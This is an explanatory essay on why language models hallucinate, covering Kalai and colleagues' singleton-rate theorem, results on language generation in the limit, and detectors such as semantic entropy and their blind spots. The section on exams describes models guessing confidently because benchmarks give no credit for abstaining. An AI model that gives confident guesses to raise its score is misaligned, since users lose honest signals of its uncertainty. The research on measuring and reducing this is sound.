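It is easy to build a program that never makes a false statement, by having it reply "I don't know" to everything or repeat random sentences from an error-free collection. Neither program would closely match the probabilities of real text, as base models are trained to do, and the theorem is about models that do.

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each group. All the training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from the model belongs to E.

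They then define a second task, called "Is it valid?" Half of the test items are valid texts, which turn up as often as they do in real text. The other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. Any language model can do this task. It computes the probability of the text in front of it, labels the text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, and labels it an error otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, and the theorem relates it to the error rate:

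err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text that those texts make up.

The proof has a separate case for each of the two ways to mislabel a text. Suppose the model labels an error as valid. That error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which is the source of the factor of 2.

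Now suppose the model mislabels some valid texts as errors, and these make up 20% of real text. They are 10% of the test, because only half of the test consists of valid texts. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Very little of that can go to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them below the threshold and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest of the 20% must go to errors.

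For a single birthday, the theorem's lower bound nearly equals the model's actual error rate. Out of 365 dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. Only the label for the true date is wrong, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

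### Why training keeps δ small

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires only the weaker condition that the model and real text match at one threshold.

Base-model training pushes towards this match. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability the model gave to the text that followed. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of real text but the model gives them only 60%. Scaling their probabilities up a little, and the others down, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the loss's slope under this adjustment equals δ. Training can still improve the model if δ is not zero, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with a small δ.

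The preprint reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards they matched less well.

A model can be calibrated in this sense and still be inaccurate. One that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero and produces mostly errors. Poor calibration doesn't make a model truthful either. A model that always answers 1 January for someone born in October makes a consistent error rather than a confabulation. It is wrong every time, even though its δ is 1 and the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

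### Counting the facts that appear once

To derive a number from the theorem, Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. These 200 are singletons, so the singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

The singleton rate estimates how many birthdays are missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton, in which case none of the other 999 mentions that person. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new statements should concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

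The training text offers no clue to those people's birthdays. Because training never touched the missing dates, we can treat them as drawn at random after training, as the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* does. No rule for labelling dates can then beat chance, and on average the model mislabels half of this part of the test. Half of 20% is 10%, and the factor of 2 doubles that to 20%, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

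The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other people are missing from the training data. The model may still get the singletons' own birthdays right, and an ideal learner would remember all 200.

The full result subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training statements. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. With N = 1,000, the third term is about 2.4, which makes the minimum far less than zero, so the small example only illustrates the reasoning. With 100 million statements, the term shrinks to 0.015, and a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 18%, less δ. This minimum can't be raised much, because a calibrated learner that memorises every date it has seen and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else would be wrong about 20% of the time.

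Country capitals are different because they appear often in training text. Their singleton rate is practically zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong. Spelling is easy because it follows patterns that carry over to new sentences, so a model can tell valid from invalid text without having seen the exact example. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses pet photographs to illustrate the difference. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs, but it can't learn to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph, however many it is given.

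A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the theorem gives only a minimum error rate. Books and articles usually get many mentions, in reading lists, CVs and other people's references, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a model represents its training data badly. In a clearer case from their preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

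### Abstention and the limits of the theorem

The singleton result assumes that each question has one correct answer, written in one way, and that the answer to one question gives no hint about another. It also assumes that people's questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Real text contains false dates and several ways of writing true ones, and Kalai and colleagues say both should raise the error rate. They also cite an empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

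The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid reply, but a calibrated base model can't use it to avoid errors, because it learns to abstain about as often as its training text does. The people who wrote that text knew different things from the model. Someone who writes an obituary usually knows when the person was born and gives the date, so the model learns that a date comes next, even for a person it has never come across. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem unless they match the gaps in what the model has learned.

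Post-training can break this link by making the model more likely to abstain where it has no information. The model then stops matching the probabilities of ordinary text, δ becomes large, and the theorem no longer sets a useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a system that combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

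### How exams reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. Guessing therefore gives the model a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure it is.

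"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, so a wrong guess can still score higher than an honest "I don't know."

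Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has shaped any company's training. Developers can also reward models directly for abstaining, as GPT-5-mini's many refusals suggest.

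### Stating the penalty in the question

The proposed remedy is an open rubric, which puts the scoring rule in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the model should always make its best guess.

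Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in the main tests as well as in specialised tests of hallucination. A single model can then do well under every rule by adjusting how often it abstains. If nobody states the rule, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher will depend on which rule is used.

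Kalai and colleagues tried this with SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. Other researchers use agreement between repeated answers to detect confabulations. The table gives the results when the question stated no rubric. The error rates were calculated by subtracting published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

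| Model | Correct without safeguard | Correct with safeguard | Wrong without safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For every model, the safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones. With GPT-5, it reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and correct answers by 7. But it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The errors that remained were those where two draws gave the same wrong answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the most.

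The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in the question. Stating a penalty of 1 was enough to change the models' behaviour. Without the safeguard, Grok 4's average score under that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the penalty. Adding the safeguard raised all four models' scores further, Grok 4's to 0.26.

The safeguard also did better when the stated penalty was zero, but it worked differently there. Abstaining has no benefit under that rule, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead. Adapting the safeguard to the rule in this way can avoid the loss of accuracy that the original version would still suffer by abstaining.

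Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A test without a stated rule is closer to everyday use, where the model still has to work out how much an error would matter.

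### Is guessing all a model can do?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this whole explanation. It argues that saying models guess because guessing is rewarded assumes they could do something else, such as withhold an answer, when all they ever do is generate text. On this view, incentives would change the style of the output but not the cause of hallucination.

A language model always generates something, but that can be "I don't know", which training can make more or less likely. It matters whether a model says this in response to the right questions, and the SimpleQA results suggest that GPT-5-mini does so fairly well. When told that there was no penalty, the model attempted nearly every question. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of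 those it gave before, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

Training experiments support the same conclusion. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026), which builds partly on the incentive argument, notes that much other research on abstention uses unanswerable or underspecified questions, for which declining is the right response. Success on such questions doesn't show that a model can recognise gaps in its own knowledge. SimpleQA is a better test of that, since its questions have answers.

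### New members of a hidden set

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never been given a person's birthday can only guess or abstain. But a new idea can be valid without having appeared anywhere, just as a number can be even without anyone having written it down.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this kind of novelty as a game. The players start with a list of candidate "languages", each of which can be any infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly chooses one and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the generator must produce a member of the hidden set that the opponent hasn't yet shown. It succeeds if it makes only a finite number of errors, however long the game goes on.

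Suppose the hidden set is either all positive whole numbers or only the even ones, and the opponent begins with 2, 8 and 4. Those numbers fit both sets, so the generator can't determine which is the hidden one, but it will be right in either case if it always names a new even number.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if it never ends. The result was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that for many such lists no algorithm can reliably work out which set the opponent chose, even with unlimited examples. So producing new valid items is easier than identifying the rule behind them.

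*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the algorithm, which keeps the candidate sets that contain all the examples so far and arranges them in a chain, each inside the one before. It then picks a new item from a set far along the chain. After enough examples, the hidden set is in the chain and every later set lies inside it, so the items the algorithm picks belong to the hidden set, though they may cover only a small part of it. In the game with two candidates, a generator that sticks to even numbers never produces an odd one, even if odd numbers are allowed.

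### The trade-off between validity and breadth

With only those two candidates, the generator can fix this by naming odd numbers as soon as the opponent shows one. Longer lists of candidates can make the problem unsolvable.

For each limit, one candidate set contains all the square numbers plus every whole number up to that limit. With a limit of 10, the set is 1 to 10, then 16, 25, 36 and so on. One more candidate contains all the whole numbers. Now suppose a generator could always settle on exactly the right set. The opponent shows squares and numbers up to 10 until the generator settles on the set with a limit of 10. Then the opponent shows 11 and continues until the generator settles on a limit of 11. If this goes on for ever, the opponent will have shown every whole number, so the hidden set is the one that contains them all, yet the generator will have kept returning to sets that leave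 most of them out. If the generator instead settles on the set of all whole numbers at some point, the opponent can stop raising the limit, and the generator will be wrong.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a general version in which the examples are drawn at random from the hidden set. They call a generator consistent if, as the number of examples grows, the probability that it can produce anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string goes to one. If identification is impossible for a list of candidates, no generator in a very wide class can have both properties for that list. The class includes any program that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each token. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language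 Generation in the Limit*, reach a similar negative result for generators that must eventually list everything in the hidden set.

Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. If an example shows that 11 is not in the set, the limit is at most 10 and few possibilities remain. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a generator given both valid and invalid examples can have both consistency and breadth for any countable list. They suggest that post-training feedback, which marks some replies as bad, could reduce hallucination and preserve variety for the same reason.

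The trade-off is also milder if the generator must cover only part of the set. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, showed that a generator can eventually stop making errors and still cover a positive fraction of the hidden set. They later raised the guaranteed fraction to one half, the highest possible, because the opponent can always use up the other half. In the example with squares, once the opponent shows 1,000, which is not a square, every number up to 1,000 must be valid, and the generator can go back and fill in the missing ones.

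*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures coverage in stretches anywhere along the list instead of from the beginning. It finds that a generator with good average coverage may still have to leave some stretches nearly empty.

### When occasional errors help

A generator may take a very long time to go back and fill in gaps. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each item a deadline that depends on its position in the hidden set, and counts the item only if the generator produces it in time. The opponent in the example can now show only squares and small numbers until the deadlines for many larger numbers have passed, and a generator that names only numbers it can be sure of will miss those deadlines.

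Ganju and colleagues prove that for some lists of candidates, including chains of sets like this one, any generator that eventually stops making errors can end up covering a zero fraction of the hidden set on time, whatever the deadlines. A generator that may keep making errors, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, can cover half of the set on time, provided the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to an item's position. If they grow only in proportion, coverage can again fall to zero.

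How many errors are necessary depends on the deadlines. If the item in position i is due by step i², the number of errors must grow roughly as the square root of the number of outputs, which means about 1,000 errors in a million outputs. In the example, the errors come from guessing numbers just above the highest known limit. Some of these guesses turn out to be valid, so producing valid new items early requires making some errors.

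Allowing more errors does not always increase coverage. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied collections too large to list as first, second, third and so on. On some of them, a generator can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors, even though the share of errors shrinks to zero. They also built a collection on which a generator can eventually stop making errors, but the fraction it covers is always zero, however many errors it is allowed.

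### From number games to chat models

The definitions of consistency and breadth depend on what a generator can produce, regardless of how often it does. Without a cut-off such as top-k or top-p, a chat model can produce any string up to its maximum length, including every false one. By the strict definition, it is inconsistent even if it makes only one error in a billion replies. We therefore can't infer from the trade-off that Kalavasis and colleagues proved how often a real model hallucinates, or whether raising its temperature would produce more good ideas.

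Chat models also differ from the generator in the game. They can abstain, while the generator must produce an item at every step. Their post-training includes examples of bad replies, and their users want a few good answers, not every valid one. The measured loss of variety after post-training resembles the narrowing in the game, but a narrow set of training examples explains it more directly.

The game also treats all unseen members of the hidden set as equally good discoveries, so 1,000,002 is as good as any other new even number. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) adds a requirement of value in a model of mathematical research, with one set of formally acceptable statements and a hidden set of valuable ones. The generator must cover as much of the valuable set as it can without leaving the formal one. The result, described in the paper's subtitle as "the provable necessity of trivia," is that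 a generator that searches widely enough to find valuable mathematics must also produce statements that are correct but not worth having.

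## Asking the same question many times: semantic entropy and the errors it misses

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates. At least two had to be wrong, so repeating a question can expose a guess even when nobody knows the right answer. The two-answer safeguard on SimpleQA relied on this. Semantic entropy, the best-known version of the idea, draws more answers and measures how much they disagree.

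### Grouping answers by meaning

A model may consistently give the right answer but word it differently each time. Asked which country has fado as its national music, it might answer "Portugal", "It's Portugal" or "Fado is the national music of Portugal", and a word-for-word comparison would count these as three different answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compare the meanings of the answers, in three steps.

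The first step is to sample several answers, usually ten, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, and found that the exact settings made little difference. They also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. They treated this as the model's main answer and marked it right or wrong.

In the second step, software sorts the sampled answers into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges entailment, and Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for short answers. The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

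The software can sort answers into too many groups or too few. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software made two groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe the opposite mistake. Asked what encephalitis inflames, a model answered "brain" on some draws and "central nervous system" on others, and the software treated the two as the same.

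The third step is to calculate the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

with one term in the sum for each group. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the software draws ten answers. Four say 1931, three say 1932, two say 1928 and one says 1940, in various wordings. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The corresponding values of −p log p are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, so H is about 1.28 nats. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the only share is 1 and H is 0, because log 1 is 0. If all ten have different meanings, H reaches its highest possible value, log 10, or about 2.30.

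| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) | Number of equally common answers with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10 |

H doesn't depend on which answer is right. It would be 1.28 whether the bridge opened in 1931, 1940 or some other year. A system can treat a high value as a warning and abstain, tell the user that it is unsure, or look the answer up.

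This example uses the discrete version of the method, which only counts answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens. To correct for this, Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, though they say this correction has little theoretical justification. The discrete and standard versions worked about equally well. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial models whose providers don't reveal the probabilities. It also works when users can't adjust the temperature, as long as the provider's fixed setting leaves some randomness.

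### The original results and two related methods

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 400 questions from each of five collections, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Six open chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered the questions. Some collections come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left the passages out because models that had them made too few mistakes to study.

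The measure of each detector was its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and collection, which means it gave the wrong answer the higher risk score in about four pairs out of five. Entropy without the grouping by meaning averaged 0.691. A method called P(True), which shows the model its own answers and asks whether the main one is true, averaged 0.698, and a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong averaged 0.687.

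These scores count every wrong answer, including consistent errors, which the method is not designed to detect. Its AUC for confabulations alone should therefore be higher than 0.790. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that confabulations must have been a large part of these models' errors, because a method that detects only confabulations outperformed the other methods.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) had already used repeated sampling to check longer replies one sentence at a time. The software draws more replies to the same prompt and tests whether they support or contradict each sentence of the first reply. It can compare words, use a model trained to recognise contradictions, or ask a language model. Each sentence gets its own score, which is useful when a reply mixes true and false statements.

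Both methods require a lot of computing. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer, since the software must generate the extra answers and compare them. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) cut almost all of this extra computing. For each training question, they stored the activations from one greedy answer, then drew ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They labelled each question as high or low in entropy and trained a simple probe to predict the label from the activations. The training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels depend only on how much the model's answers differ in meaning.

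After training, the probe needs only one answer. It can also predict from the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, with slightly lower accuracy. To check that the probe was picking up uncertainty and not just the type of question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the passages that contained the answers. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

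These probes detected wrong answers on question sets outside their training data better than probes trained on right and wrong answers, by 2 to 10 points of AUC depending on the model. They did not match full semantic entropy, and they share its main weakness. A mistake that the model repeats has low entropy, so the probe learns to treat it as safe. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later probes that check long replies, also with less computation than repeated sampling.

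### Detection in 2026

Later comparisons have been less favourable to semantic entropy. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, using open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The datasets covered summaries, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools as well as quiz questions. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model. Detectors with access to a model's activations had the highest potential scores, but that access did not reliably improve their results. Gathering the evidence, for instance by drawing extra answers, often used most of the computing resources a detector needed.

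*BEACON* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.579 for its approximation of SelfCheckGPT. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other measurements, including the stability of answers when the question was paraphrased and the consistency of the model's written reasoning, reached 0.825 in its best run. The gap of 0.23 is probably somewhat too large because it uses the combined detector's best run, but measuring disagreement between answers clearly missed a lot of useful evidence.

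Repeated sampling may also work less well on stronger models. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared three families of detector, based on agreement between answers, token probabilities, and the verdict of a language model acting as judge. When Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions, the best detector in each family had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.84. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same questions, the range was 0.63 to 0.68. Chauhan attributes the drop to larger models confabulating less on such questions, so that a larger share of their remaining errors is consistent. Marking errors could also contribute, because they make up a larger share of the apparent errors when a model makes few real ones.

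The pattern did not hold on PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The best agreement-based detector did better on GPT-4o (0.77) and Gemini (0.79) than on Llama (0.67). This would make sense if strong models have learned nearly all of the popular trivia but still guess about obscure subjects, and those guesses vary from draw to draw. Newer models have overtaken all three, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between familiar and obscure facts.

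### Errors that come back on every draw

Semantic entropy does worst on popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on which models tend to repeat false beliefs. Semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.60 for all four models in the comparison, barely better than guessing. Probes of the same models' activations reached 0.80 to 0.94.

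The comparison gave the probes an advantage, because they had learned from answers labelled true or false and the researchers tested them on ready-made answers instead of text the models had written. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was close to useless on three other collections, with average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 for the eight models tested. Training on several collections at once raised these scores considerably in the chat models. On ordinary questions the probes' lead disappeared, and Qwen2-7B's own judgment of whether an answer was true did about as well as a detector based on its activations. When a model has learned a myth, its activations seem to hold information about truth that repeated answers don't reveal, but nobody has yet turned this into a detector that works on every subject.

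Consistent errors occur with ordinary questions too. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, drew ten answers from Llama 3 8B to each question in SQuAD, a question set based on Wikipedia. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. These errors have a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a question the model always answers correctly. The share of consistent errors must be higher than 12%, because a model can also repeat a mistake in different words.

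*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives a much looser count. Two ordinary language models and two text-diffusion models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answered questions from three collections, with three answers to each question. The researchers counted a question as a hallucination if none of the three answers was right. They called the hallucination a "Ghost" if at least two of the answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed.

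When asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays, one model said baseball each time, though Noto is a footballer. When asked who composed "The Mission", a model answered "various", then James Horner, then The Doors, though the composer was Ennio Morricone.

A detector based on disagreement separated Flickering errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.96, but its AUC for Ghost errors was 0.34 to 0.55. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually rated wrong answers as more certain than right ones.

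Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference follows from the definitions, since agreement both defines the two groups and serves as the detector. They therefore kept the groups fixed and instead used variation in the wording or meaning of the full replies as the detector. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and collection. For the diffusion models, they also tried a detector that used only how a single answer took shape. It reached 0.60–0.79 on the Ghost errors, so these are harder, but not impossible, to detect.

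Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the hallucinations for three of the models, and 16% to 30% for Dream, one of the diffusion models. But three draws are too few to establish that an error is consistent. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer half the time and otherwise gives a new wrong answer on each draw. The repeated answer has a 50% chance of appearing at least twice in three draws, so half of such cases would count as Ghosts. Ten draws would typically give five matching answers and five that all differ, with a semantic entropy of about 1.5 nats, which the method would easily flag.

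The share of errors that repeated sampling misses depends heavily on how a repeated error is defined. It was 12% when ten answers had to be identical and often over 60% when two out of three had to match. Kim and colleagues found a share between these, with 36% of wrong answers persisting through every variation they tried. The share also depends on the model, because the same question can produce a repeated error in one model and a varying one in another. Dream and LLaDA, the other diffusion model, both hallucinated on 347 of the same questions. Of these, 181 were Ghosts for LLaDA but Flickering for Dream, and only 17 were Flickering for LLaDA but Ghosts for Dream.

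### Two attempts to expose repeated errors

Li, Dai and Li tried to make the errors vary by training models further on questions paired with several wordings of the same correct answer. They hoped that a model with more varied wording would also vary its content when unsure. This seems to have happened, since the answers' meanings spread out mainly on questions the model got wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the AUC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to 0.839. But ordinary training on single correct answers had already raised it to 0.803, so the variety accounts for only about a third of the gain. For one of the other pairings of model and question collection, ordinary training beat two of the three versions of the varied training.

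Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for errors in a different way, by testing how fragile an answer is. They suggest that a well-learned fact draws on many examples, so it should survive small changes to the model, while a memorised mistake depends on only a few and should be fragile. Their method adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measures how much this changes the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the weights to make the same answer more likely. A large change suggests a fragile answer. They report better detection than methods based on entropy or activations alone.

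The method needs access to the model's weights, so users of commercial chatbots can't run it. The reasoning behind it also seems better suited to mistakes learned from a few bad examples than to popular myths. The myth that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon appears in many texts, so by the same reasoning it should be as firmly fixed in a model as a fact.

### Consistency and confidence

Chauhan's study is named after DECK, a classification of errors by whether they repeat and how probable their tokens are. The four types are Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted, and a different set of detectors misses each one.

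| | The wrong answer changes between draws | The wrong answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High token probabilities | Drift. Agreement checks and a judge can detect it. | Entrenched. Only a judge can detect it. |
| Low token probabilities | Confabulation. All three kinds of detector can find it. | Knotted. Token probabilities and a judge can detect it. |

Chauhan uses "confabulation" for one cell only. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, Drift is confabulation too.

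Answers can vary even when most of their tokens have high probabilities, because a single uncertain token can decide the answer. Suppose a reply has 12 tokens, the first token of a person's name has a probability of 0.3, and the other 11 have 0.98 each. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.89, so the reply looks confident overall, but seven draws in ten would start a different name.

Entrenched errors don't vary across repeated answers or have low probability, so detecting them requires an outside judge. A judge helps only if it doesn't share the mistake, and models trained on similar text often share misconceptions. Chauhan therefore included a judge from a company that had built none of the three models being tested.

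To test the classification, Chauhan looked at wrong answers on which the judge and another detector disagreed. Most fell where the table predicts. This is a fair test because Chauhan did not use the judge's verdicts to define the cells, whereas disagreements between the other two detectors fit the table by construction. On Gemini's wrong answers to trivia questions, the judge and the agreement check gave different verdicts half the time, so each could catch errors the other missed.

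All three kinds of detector failed on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions, with the best AUC for each kind between 0.48 and 0.59. The models had often invented an answer, given its tokens high probabilities and repeated it on every draw, and the judges also failed to recognize it as invented. Chauhan recommends filtering out such questions before a model answers them.

### Changing the prompt instead of the seed

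An answer that stays the same under every random seed may still change when the wording or layout of the question changes. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options in a different order. They counted the option with the highest average token probability as the model's answer. This involved no random draw, so any change in the answer came from the prompt.

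Changing the form of the questions in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, changed the models' accuracy by no more than about half a percentage point, but it changed the answers to more than half of the questions. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, had an accuracy of about 29% and changed its answers to 52% of the questions. Its accuracy barely changed because it got about as many questions newly right as newly wrong. The measure counts a question as changed if any two forms get different answers, so the percentage would rise if the researchers tried more forms.

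One question described a woman 28 weeks pregnant with possible Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed. The chat version chose tetracycline every time, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of the correct answer, amoxicillin. A single test would have recorded the same mistake for both. A doctor who asked the base model twice might notice the problem, but the chat model would repeat its dangerous advice.

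The models were about as accurate overall on TruthfulQA as on Med-HALT, but only about a fifth of their TruthfulQA answers changed with the prompt. Their errors on TruthfulQA were mostly consistent, while those on Med-HALT were mostly arbitrary. Ganesh and colleagues also found that existing hallucination detectors mainly track whether an answer is consistent, not whether it is correct. A correct answer that depends on the order of the options is partly luck, and they argue that users should trust it no more than a wrong one.

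Rewording a question between draws can therefore expose some errors that a new seed leaves unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method, and it is easy to do by hand. But it can't expose a misconception that the model repeats under every wording. The experiments by Ganesh and colleagues also covered only multiple-choice questions, where it is simple to tell whether two answers differ.

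### Questions with more than one good answer

Using semantic entropy to detect errors means treating disagreement between answers as a sign of error, which assumes that the question has one right answer. "When was she born?" has only one, so if ten draws give ten different dates, at least nine are wrong.

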